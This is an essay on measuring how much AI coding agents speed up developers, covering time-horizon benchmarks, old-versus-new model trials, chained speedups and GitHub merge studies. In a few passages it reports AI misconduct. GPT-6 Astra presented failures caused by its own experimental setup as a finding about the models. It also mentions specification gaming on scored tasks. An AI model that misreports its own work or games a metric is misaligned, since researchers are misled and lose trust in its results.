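A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It is shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days but within that estimate's confidence interval. If "a work week" means a horizon of 40 hours, it is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which would take seven and a half months at the January rate. METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, and Epoch AI had tested GPT-6 Astra by October, so the new estimate is close to the old trend. It is above the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of 2026, but below the 100 hours or more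 that Cotra had come to expect by March.

The update also includes robustness checks and introduces a capability index, the MCI. Epoch AI already publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets Epoch use more data but makes the score harder to interpret than task length. If a score has no natural zero, it can't meaningfully double, so its growth rate can't be compared with that of uplift. Researchers could still test whether models with higher scores give developers more uplift.

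Longer tasks make it expensive to measure how long people take without AI, a problem the uplift trials also faced. METR typically had about four people attempt each of its older tasks. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, which would cost $24,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first uplift trial. Thirty such tasks would cost $720,000. The people would have to work without AI, because otherwise the "human time" for a task would shrink whenever the tools improved. Estimating these times would be much cheaper, but an error that grows with task length would distort the trend.

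Human time is also a less clear measure when tasks take weeks. Cotra argues that people can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but can divide a month-long project into parts. If agents can do the same, those that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. The horizon could then rise sharply without much change in what agents can do in any one part. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning how to divide a six-month project could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, because that time would grow more slowly than the time for one person.

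The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

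### How benchmark tasks differ from project work

The tasks in METR's older suite are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Work on a real project usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR therefore thinks its human times, which come from newcomers, probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does it every day.

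A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter for uplift. Suppose a change to a project would take a newcomer eight hours and the project's maintainer two. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at it half the time. Whoever uses the agent spends 40 minutes instructing it and checking the result, then does the work by hand if it failed.

| | By hand | With the agent, on average | Speed |
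|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 8 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1.71x |
| Maintainer | 2 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.20x |

The same agent gives the newcomer a large speedup and the maintainer a modest one. If the maintainer needed more than an hour to instruct the agent and check its work, the agent would slow them down.

Project maintainers may also reject code that passes a benchmark's tests. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects and scores solutions with automated tests. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing pull requests from recent agents. An agent that scores 80% might therefore produce acceptable code for only about 40% of the problems.

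A rejected pull request can still save time. On a real project, a contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR warns against judging agents' usefulness from scores achieved without human feedback or more careful setup. Uplift depends on how long the repairs take. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on every one-hour task, the developer needs ten minutes to check each solution, and half of the solutions need repair. If each repair takes 30 minutes, the average task takes 25 minutes and the developer works 2.4 times as fast. If each repair takes an hour, the developer works only 1.5 times as fast, though the benchmark score is 100% in both cases.

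Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded six models on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though those two have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

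The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher would have had to find the mistake and rerun the experiment to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

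Epoch was testing whether AI could take over a task completely, which is much harder than saving someone time. Its staff could presumably use some of the failed work as a draft, but Hong and colleagues say a person would still have to check it and fix each mistake. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, so the results may also understate how useful the models are to developers. Epoch had planned to include the task of making a basic chart, but removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

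Benchmarks can also underestimate agents. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from the agents' measured time horizons. These tasks were unusually well specified, so they are weak evidence of how agents would perform on projects where the maintainers' preferences are unwritten.

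### Could the level be wrong but the growth right?

A benchmark can overstate how useful agents are and still measure their rate of improvement correctly. If maintainers always finished tasks in a quarter of the time newcomers take, METR's horizons would be a quarter as long measured in maintainers' time, but they would still double every 131 days. Agents would reach any given horizon two doublings, or about nine months, later.

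METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The similar trends make it more plausible that growth carries over from one kind of work to another, but they don't establish that the gap between benchmark tasks and project work is constant.

The gap could easily widen as tasks get longer, because knowing a project may help more on a large change than on a small one. Suppose a maintainer is twice as fast as a newcomer on tasks that take the newcomer one hour, and eight times as fast on tasks that take the newcomer 32 hours. When an agent's horizon grows from one hour to 32 in the newcomer's time, it grows from 30 minutes to four hours in the maintainer's. That is three doublings instead of five over the same period, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes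 218.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend is wrong about growth as well as level. Naam compares projections of the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 were constant, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail the projections by about 22 months, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections did.

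If that continued, benchmark growth would be a poor guide to growth in usefulness. But four months is less than one doubling at the January rate, so one slow period is weak evidence of a lasting difference. The METR figures in the comparison are also estimates derived from scores on Epoch's index, because METR's old suite couldn't measure the newest models. And Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would limit the measured success rate however good the models became.

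A better test would have several generations of models attempt the same real changes to the same projects. Maintainers would review the results without knowing which model had written them. Researchers could then calculate each model's horizon twice, counting a success first when the code passes automated tests and then when a maintainer would merge it. These invented results show the difference they would be looking for:

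| Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions, if only the level is wrong | If the growth is wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 16 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The researchers would have to keep every task, including those the newest models solve easily. If they dropped each task once a model had mastered it, as Epoch did with its chart, the average score could stay flat while the models took over more and more of the work. Maintainers would also need to review the old and new models' code together, because reviewing standards might change over the years. If the maintainers recorded how long each repair took, the test would also give a rough idea of the time saved, although somebody would still have to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand.

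## Can comparing a newer model with an older one replace the condition without AI?

Researchers can drop the no-AI condition by randomly assigning each participant either an older or a newer model. The difference between the two groups' results measures what the newer model adds. By repeating this for each generation of models, researchers could track how fast uplift grows, even if nobody is willing to work without AI.

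Participants have much less to lose if they may be assigned an older model rather than no AI. For example, if a job would take a developer nine hours by hand, one hour and 48 minutes with an older model, and one hour with the newest, giving up AI would add eight hours, while using the older model would add only 48 minutes.

The design also separates the effect of better models from that of more skilful users, which METR's second trial couldn't do. Both groups work in the same months and come from the same pool of people, so neither has an extra year's practice with AI. Because both use AI, the comparison doesn't depend on whether developers have become slower at working without it.

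A speedup over an older model is different from a speedup over no AI, and people could easily confuse the two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison.

### Do people accept the weaker model?

Google has run a similar trial on 29,000 of its developers. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version trained further on Google's own code and documents. The design was the same as for comparing a newer model with an older one, except that neither model was from an older generation. Google randomly assigned each developer one of the two versions for seven working days in September 2025, without telling anyone which one they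 had.

Developers with the customized version needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted, and each exchange took 9% less time. The share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 17% higher. They also submitted 11% to 14% more changes made with the AI agent, though part of that increase could come from using the agent more often rather than getting more done.

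Some developers with the standard version complained that the AI had got worse and tried to get around the experiment to regain the customized one. So a milder form of the refusal problem can occur even when everyone has AI. If the people who gain most from the better model are also the most likely to regain access to it, the trial will understate the difference between the models. This should be less of a problem in a one-day paid trial than in an experiment on people's everyday tools.

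### The LessWrong proposal and METR's pilot

The LessWrong proposal recommends comparing each model with its successor mainly because people increasingly won't work without AI. Researchers could instead reuse old tasks that already have human completion times, such as those in METR's time-horizon suite, but those tasks are going out of date and agents can now do many of them alone. If both groups have AI, researchers can write new tasks whenever they need them. The proposal calls for tasks that are economically important, fairly hard and easy to grade.

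The proposal estimates a cost of about $10,000 per new model, or $200 an hour, for 50 tasks that each take an engineer with AI about an hour. It also suggests having two or three engineers attempt each task, which would double or triple the cost. Each engineer would also need different tasks for each model, because people solve a problem faster the second time.

METR published a pilot of this design on 30 November 2026. METR researchers Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task of shortening the runtime of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. Each attempt was limited to eight hours of active human time. When METR listed fixed-task trials among its options in February, it was still thinking of comparing work with and without AI.

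Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x. METR published this result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research posts.

Counting active human time makes it easier to time people who do other work while an agent runs, but it leaves out waiting time and computing power. If one model runs long experiments between instructions, a participant might actively work for the same four hours as with the other model but wait two days for the result and use far more computing power.

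### How two performance curves give one speedup

To calculate such a speedup, researchers record the best result each group has reached after each hour of work. They then take the older model's final result and find when the newer model's group first matched it. In this invented example, the script takes 60 minutes to run at the start:

| Active human time | Runtime with the older model | Runtime with the newer model |
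|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 4 hours | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5 hours | 29 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |

The older model's group gets the runtime down to 25 minutes after eight hours. The newer model's group gets there in 4.4 hours, so the speedup is 1.8x.

The speedup depends on the target level of performance. The older model's group takes four hours to reach 31 minutes and the newer model's group takes three, a speedup of only 1.33x. At the two-hour mark the speedup is 1.2x. METR's 1.8x likewise measures how much sooner people reached one particular level of performance, and a shorter or longer trial might have given a different number.

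A speedup in human time can also look much larger than the difference in the finished work. In the example, the newer model's script runs only 1.25 times as fast as the older model's after eight hours. Both groups have found the easy improvements by then, so each further minute of running time takes longer to cut.

This flattening makes the speedup sensitive to small errors. If the older model's group had finished with a runtime of 26 minutes, the newer model's group would have matched it in four hours, a speedup of 2x. At 24 minutes, matching it would have taken 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.67x. A 4% error in the runtime therefore changes the speedup by about 10%. With only a few participants in each group, one unusually good idea could easily change the runtime that much.

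### The 1.8x beside the benchmark gap

The two models are much further apart on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as graphic design, architecture, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Fable 5 scores 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and 16.1% in Human Progress' copy. The copy lists Opus 4.6, the previous leader, at 4.17%.

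The score therefore rose almost fourfold between the pilot's two models, while people's speed rose 1.8-fold. Part of the rise in score probably comes from the newer models' stronger agent software, and few of the projects resemble speeding up a script. Success rates are also capped at 100%, unlike speed, so if Opus 4.6 had already succeeded on half the projects, no later model could have more than doubled its score.

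The time horizon is a better match for a speedup because it has no upper limit. METR tested Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fable 5.1 was available by October, so Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came out at most about nine months apart. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it doubles at most 2.1 times in that period, a 4.2-fold increase. The 1.8x then works out to 1.33x per doubling. If the models came out closer together, the gain per doubling was larger, provided both are on the trend.

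That is more than the 1.14x and 1.26x per doubling implied by METR's two trials, though it is within the rough interval for the returning developers, which reaches 1.53x. Fable 5 may be above the trend, or the gain from each doubling may be growing. But the figure comes from a single task, so it could also be high by chance or because Fable 5 is especially good at that kind of work.

Google's trial had the opposite pattern, with a small benchmark gap and larger differences in use. The customized Gemini scored 1.05 times as high as the standard version on SWE-bench Verified and had the same narrow lead on Google's internal engineering tasks, but its code survived 17% more often. Kini and colleagues report that the standard version took many more turns to get Google's own build rules and imports right, which is local knowledge that a public benchmark doesn't test. Benchmark gains don't convert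 into useful work at a fixed rate.

### One task is a narrow sample

Shortening a runtime suits a trial because a computer can score it and participants can keep improving their answer for all eight hours. Automatic scoring also makes it easy to train models on such tasks, so new models may improve more at them than at deciding what to build or explaining a design to colleagues. The LessWrong proposal warns that tasks chosen to be valuable and easy to check would overstate the speedup engineers get in ordinary work, but suggests measuring the bias and correcting for it.

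There is some evidence that Fable 5 is particularly strong at work like the pilot's. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes models working alone to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Fable used new ideas to improve on the best existing solution. Opus 4.8, which is newer than the pilot's Opus 4.6, couldn't improve on that solution, so it started from an earlier one and mostly shortened the training schedule.

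The title's other claim is about specification gaming, in which a model satisfies a scoring rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. For example, a fine-tuning script runs faster if it does less training, so a runtime score means little unless researchers also check that the trained model is as good as before.

Two trials outside programming suggest that the benefit of better models depends on the kind of work. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. Each 70-fold increase in the computing power used to train their model cut the time they took by 22.7%, equivalent to 13% for a tenfold increase. In a 2025 paper with the same title, Merali found that a tenfold increase saved consultants, data analysts and managers 6.3%, about half the translators' saving.

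A task that suits one generation can also become trivial for the next. Anthropic reran robotics tasks from an earlier experiment with people, this time with Opus 4.7 working alone. The model attempted each task three times and was "quite reliable" on those within its abilities. If people need eight hours to finish a task with one model and ten minutes with its successor, the formula gives a speedup of 48x. That figure is almost useless for estimating the speedup on the rest of their work. The ten minutes might also only be the time it takes to read the instructions, in which case any later model would score about the same.

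The researchers would then want to know what the human contributed. If the newer model could get the same result overnight from a single prompt, the hours participants spent with it would measure how long they chose to stay involved. Running each model alone on the task, with the same computing budget, would help show whether the newer model helps people work faster or can do the task without them.

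Experience with each model is another source of bias. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* reproduces guidance for Fable users that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive. Someone who spends the first hour of an eight-hour trial giving Fable needlessly detailed instructions makes it look less useful than it would be after a month of use. The bias could also favor Fable, because by late 2026 many participants would have used newer models every day and might have forgotten how closely they once had to supervise Opus 4.6.

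A practice session with the assigned model would reduce both problems. Giving each participant both models in random order, on two different tasks, would also cancel out differences in skill. But the tasks would have to be similarly difficult, and people might carry habits over from one model to the other.

### Chaining one generation to the next

Researchers can compare each new model with its predecessor and multiply the speedups to form a long series. Statistical agencies use the same method for chained price indexes. They compare each year's prices with the previous year's, using the goods people currently buy, and multiply the yearly changes. The index can cover decades even if people no longer buy the goods they bought at the start.

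An invented chain of four models, A to D, needs three trials. Each has a standard error of 0.12 on the log scale, slightly more precise than METR's estimate for the returning developers:

| Trial | Speedup (95% interval) | Total speedup since model A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1.5x (1.19x to 1.90x) | 1.5x (1.19x to 1.90x) |
| C against B | 1.3x (1.03x to 1.64x) | 1.95x (1.40x to 2.72x) |
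| D against C | 1.4x (1.11x to 1.77x) | 2.73x (1.82x to 4.10x) |

The total is 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.4, or 2.73x. If the trials are independent, the standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.208$$

The top of the interval is 1.6 times the bottom after the first trial and 2.3 times after the third. Each added trial makes total uplift less certain but average growth per generation more certain, because the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of trials. Taking cube roots of the last row gives growth of 1.40x per generation, with an interval of 1.22x to 1.60x. A chain of trials is therefore better suited to measuring the growth rate of uplift than its total.

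Those intervals assume that the true speedup is the same on every task. If it varies between tasks as much as medical trials vary (the standard deviation of 0.19 used earlier), the interval for the total widens to 1.3x–5.9x. Including more tasks in each trial would narrow it, but adding participants wouldn't help much.

Bias accumulates faster than random error. If every task favors the newer model by 10%, the estimate is 33% too high after three links, and a true total of 2.05x looks like 2.73x.

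Changing the tasks between trials can distort a chain even if every individual trial is accurate. The LessWrong proposal gives the example of simple components for web pages, which engineers used to build by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely took over the work. Researchers would sensibly stop using such tasks after that. But suppose these are the true speedups on two kinds of work:

| Task | B against A | C against B | C against A |
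|---|---|---|---|
| Web components | 3x | 1.1x | 3.3x |
| Code optimization | 1.1x | 3x | 3.3x |

If the first trial uses web components and the second uses code optimization, the chained speedup is 3 × 3, or 9x. But C is at most 3.3 times as fast as A on either task. Swapping the tasks would give a chained speedup of 1.21x. Overestimating is the more likely mistake, because a new model's most striking improvements are an obvious thing to test.

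Using both kinds of task in both trials would avoid the error. Researchers could also occasionally skip a generation and compare C directly with A on the tasks from both trials. If the direct result differed from the chained one by more than chance would explain, they would know that the choice of tasks was distorting the series.

Both checks require the old models to be available, and AI companies retire them. Once model A is unavailable, nobody can repeat a doubtful first link or try it on another task. Newer models can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did during its suspension. Anyone with a copy of a model with downloadable weights can keep running it, so such a model could serve as a fixed reference for many years, provided it was good enough that developers would still agree to use it.

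### The missing link to working without AI

A chain of comparisons between models, however long, can't show how much faster people are than they would be without AI. The pilot's 1.8x is consistent with Opus 4.6 making people 1.1 times as fast as working by hand and Fable 5 making them twice as fast, or with figures of 5x and 9x. It is also consistent with 0.5x and 0.9x, which would mean both models slowed people down.

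A single trial with a no-AI condition could supply the missing starting point, but the obvious candidate, METR's second trial, measured different work from the 1.8x comparison. The returning developers in that trial worked 1.22 times as fast with AI. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 2.2x for Fable 5, with a range of 1.7x to 2.9x even if the 1.8x were exact. But those developers were maintaining open-source projects, mostly with models older than Opus 4.6, and METR doesn't trust the 1.22x estimate either, so the 2.2x shouldn't be treated as a measurement of present-day uplift.

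Merali's 2025 trial avoided the problem by having over 500 professionals work on the same set of tasks with one of 13 models or with no AI. Most came from the recruitment site Prolific, and a task took them 26 minutes on average, which probably explains why going without AI was acceptable. Merali could fit one line through the results for all the models, so there was no need to chain comparisons between models.

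In Merali's study, each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, making people about 1.09 times as fast. The horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, so this is only about 1.05x per doubling. Even that estimate may be too high, because Merali gave the no-AI group the same date as a model released in November 2022. If the fit included that group, part of the apparent yearly progress is the benefit of having any AI at all.

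The trial probably understates how much better models help programmers. Participants had only a chat window with limited tools, and AI helped them much less on tasks that involved working in other software. Participants also seem to have limited what the models contributed. When the models worked alone, the quality of their work rose steadily with training compute, but the quality of people's work with them stayed flat. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work was good enough. Pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 out of 7 earned the full bonus. But the average grade with AI was 3.9, so many participants could still have earned more. Early stopping is less likely to affect a trial like METR's, which keeps people working towards an open-ended score for a fixed number of hours.

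People given any of the 13 models had 81% higher base earnings per minute than the no-AI group, because they finished acceptable work sooner. A year of model progress increased speed by only 9%. If Merali had compared only successive models, the trial would have shown the yearly improvement but missed most of the uplift.

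## Do developers finish more work when a higher-scoring model arrives or is withdrawn?

In June 2026, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 away from its users for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found that the share of users' pull requests that were merged barely changed when they lost the model or when they got it back. Hua counted finished work that developers had chosen themselves, whereas METR's trial comparing models timed people on one assigned task.

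### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

In between, most users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The benchmark counts a coding task as solved if the change passes the tests from the original fix. With 731 tasks, and allowing for sampling error, the gap is between 6 and 15 points.

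Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could identify models from public GitHub records. The affected group was 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during Fable 5's first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 that summer and never named Fable 5. Among the affected developers' pull requests that named a Claude model or carried a similar credit line, Fable 5's share was 82% before the suspension, under 1% during it, and only 27% afterward.

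Hua compared the groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose the Fable 5 users had 94% of their requests merged with the model and 90% without it. A holiday or an outage could have caused that four-point fall. If the comparison group's share fell by three points over the same days, the method attributes three points to the general trend and only the remaining point to the loss of Fable 5. This assumes that both groups' shares would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

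In Hua's version, each request counts separately:

$$M = a_j + c_d + b_k F_j + e$$

$M$ is 1 if the request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. $a_j$ is the usual merge rate of developer $j$, who opened the request, $c_d$ is the effect shared by everyone on day $d$, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. $F_j$ is 1 for the affected developers and 0 for the comparison group. $b_k$ measures how the affected group's rate in period $k$ differed from its rate during the suspension. $b_0$ covers the two weeks before the release, $b_1$ the three days of availability, $b_2$ the suspension itself, where it is zero by definition, and $b_3$ the two weeks after access returned. The main estimate is the average of $b_1$ and $b_3$.

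Hua also studied ordinary upgrades by comparing the same developers' requests in the week before a new Claude model came out with those in the week after they switched to it. The merge-rate estimate covers five upgrades between April and September 2026 and 1,208 developers. The weekly-count estimate covers six upgrades and subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch.

| Outcome | Having access to Fable 5 | Switching to a newer model |
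|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (-1.4 to +4.3) | -0.9 points (-1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (-5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 points (-1.9 to +1.8) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (-1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (-4.9% to +10.2%) |

All the intervals include zero. The new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the previous one in each upgrade for which Anthropic had published both scores.

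As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the period of the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the true difference should be close to zero. The estimate was -2.6 points, with an interval of -6.2 to +1.1. Chance could explain that difference, but it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

### Was there room for a visible gain?

In the week before the upgrades, developers who were about to switch had 94.5% of their requests merged within seven days, and 84% of these developers had every request merged. A perfect model could therefore have raised the share of requests merged by only 5.5 percentage points.

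A rough calculation shows how much the merge rate would rise if the benchmark gain carried over in full. Opus 4.8 fails 30.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Fable 5 fails 20%, about a third fewer. During the suspension, about 8% of the affected developers' requests were not merged within the week. If Fable 5 cut that share by the same proportion, using it for every request would raise the merge rate by 2.9 points. But its share of requests was on average only 54 points higher when it was available, which reduces the expected gain to about 1.5 points. Hua measured a gain of 1.4 points, which is close to that estimate, but the interval also includes no effect.

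The upgrades are better evidence. The same reasoning predicts a gain of about 1.4 points from them, but the interval's upper limit is +0.2. The interval widens to between -2.5 and +2.5 when Hua subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch and weights every developer equally. A proportional fall is also an optimistic prediction, because developers abandon some requests for reasons unrelated to the model, such as changing their minds about a feature.

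The number of merged requests per week has no upper limit, so it is more direct evidence about uplift. The six upgrades arrived an average of 65 days after the release of the model they replaced, which is half the time horizon's doubling time at METR's January rate. METR's two trials implied that uplift grows 1.14x to 1.26x each time the horizon doubles, or 7% to 12% over half a doubling time. Hua's interval includes a 7% rise, but its upper limit is slightly below 12%.

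The result doesn't really exclude even a 12% increase, because Hua measured the change in one plus the number of merged pull requests, to handle weeks with no merges. For a developer who merges two a week, a 12% increase would register as 8%. The result therefore fits either rate of growth from METR's trials. It does not fit uplift growing as fast as the horizon, which would mean about 41% more output per upgrade if developers turned the time they saved into more pull requests within a week, though some surely wouldn't.

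### A thinner experiment than the numbers suggest

The suspension could reveal less than the figure of 297 developers suggests. Only 84 of them opened a request with a Claude line while Fable 5 was unavailable, and those requests were about 7% of the group's total. Only about 1% of all merged Claude Code requests name the model in their description. Hua found that requests naming the model are merged about as often as others, but the people who write them may still work differently.

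Three days is also very little time to learn a model. During those days, the share of the group's requests with a Claude line rose from about 7% to 16.5%, so people were probably trying out the new tool as well as doing their normal work.

After the suspension, many developers stayed with other models. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 the day before access returned. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that a new safety filter sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. On Mercor's own software benchmark, the restored Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about 10 points below its debut, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead roughly halved. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how, even in June, Fable 5's standing in independent tests depended on whether testers counted its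 refusals as failures.

Hua answers several of these points in the appendices. Dividing the estimate by the 54-point difference in use gives an effect of +2.7 points (interval -2.6 to +8.0) for a request that used Fable 5. Including all the affected developers' requests, whether or not they name a model, gives +0.5 (-2.3 to +3.3). But Fable 5's name appears on only 14% of those requests in its first three days and on 2% after its return, so this second estimate would heavily dilute a real effect.

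The result also depends on the weighting. The main estimate weights every request equally, so prolific developers dominate it. When each developer counts equally, the effect is +3.7 points on requests with a Claude line, with a very wide interval (-5.5 to +12.9), and +3.6 points on all requests (+0.1 to +7.1). The estimate for all requests is the only one in the suspension analysis whose interval excludes zero. Hua concedes that a typical developer may have gained a few points more than the average request.

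### What a merge leaves out

Hua read the merge records of 2,019 sampled requests. In 95% of them, the developer who opened the request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median wait was under half an hour. A merge in this sample therefore means only that the developer thought the work was done.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by contrast, project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes without knowing where they came from. Hua acknowledges that his estimates are too small if better models mostly produce code that a stranger would accept more readily.

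Merge counts also don't measure how long each request takes. Suppose a developer finishes five requests a week, and each takes three hours of instructing and correcting the older model but only two with the newer one. The developer saves five hours a week, but the merge count rises only if they spend that time on more requests rather than on planning, rest or more careful design.

Harder work could also hide a gain. If developers gave Fable 5 the problems they had been putting off, its merge rate could stay flat while the value of the work rose. Hua found little sign of this after the upgrades. Descriptions were about as long as before, and they mentioned about as many files and mentioned new features about as often, though these are crude measures of difficulty. Among developers who used both models around the suspension, requests naming Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, but the interval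 runs from 9% fewer to 48% more.

On quality, developers reversed 17 of 5,878 merged requests in the suspension sample within 30 days, and the rate was 0.3% for both models. Hua's data don't include repairs made without formally reversing the original change.

Hua defends the measure on the grounds that a merge remains the best public sign that a developer considered code good enough to keep. Hua agrees that only a randomized trial could measure time saved, but points out that trials usually set people unfamiliar tasks and that participants often don't use the tool they are assigned. That is a fair reason to study merges as well, but merges still don't measure time saved. The title's claim that the models "did not get more work done" is stronger than the evidence, which shows only that the number of finished requests did not detectably rise soon after a switch.

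The paper makes a more convincing case against ranking models by their raw merge rates. On seven Wednesdays after the suspension, developers merged 91.7% of requests naming Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. Comparing requests by the same developer in the same repository cut that gap from 2.6 points to 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. Most of Opus 4.8's apparent lead therefore came from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories.

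### Starting to use AI makes a much larger difference

Two other studies from 2026 compare developers before and after they adopt AI, and both find large effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged requests per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21 requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

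The researchers also used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer's output before and after first using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first use and kept growing with accumulated use, reaching about 1.46x. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

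Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase, because the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Working more days accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of requests that reverse earlier work didn't go up, but this is only weak evidence against slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. Most of the gain was in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, output rose 12% with AI use, which could be chance. METR's first trial also took place in older repositories.

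The second study is much larger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched adopters among more than 100,000 GitHub developers with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. They followed the output through successive stages, from lines of code to published releases:

| Weekly output after adoption | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
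| Lines of code | 3.3x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.3x |

The headline increase of 180% is in commits, while releases rose by 30%. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To test for that, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after developers took up a paid GitHub subscription, but rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any machine. Some, but probably not most, of the measured AI effect could therefore be activity that would have happened anyway.

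### Did the newer models add anything on top?

The two adoption studies have conflicting results on model upgrades. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, AI users gained no more than non-users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That test was weak, because by the last release only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use. About a third of the developers classed as never using AI had also opened requests that the company labeled as AI-written. The analysis adjusted for accumulated AI use, which removes part of a better model's effect if the model raises output by leading people to use AI more.

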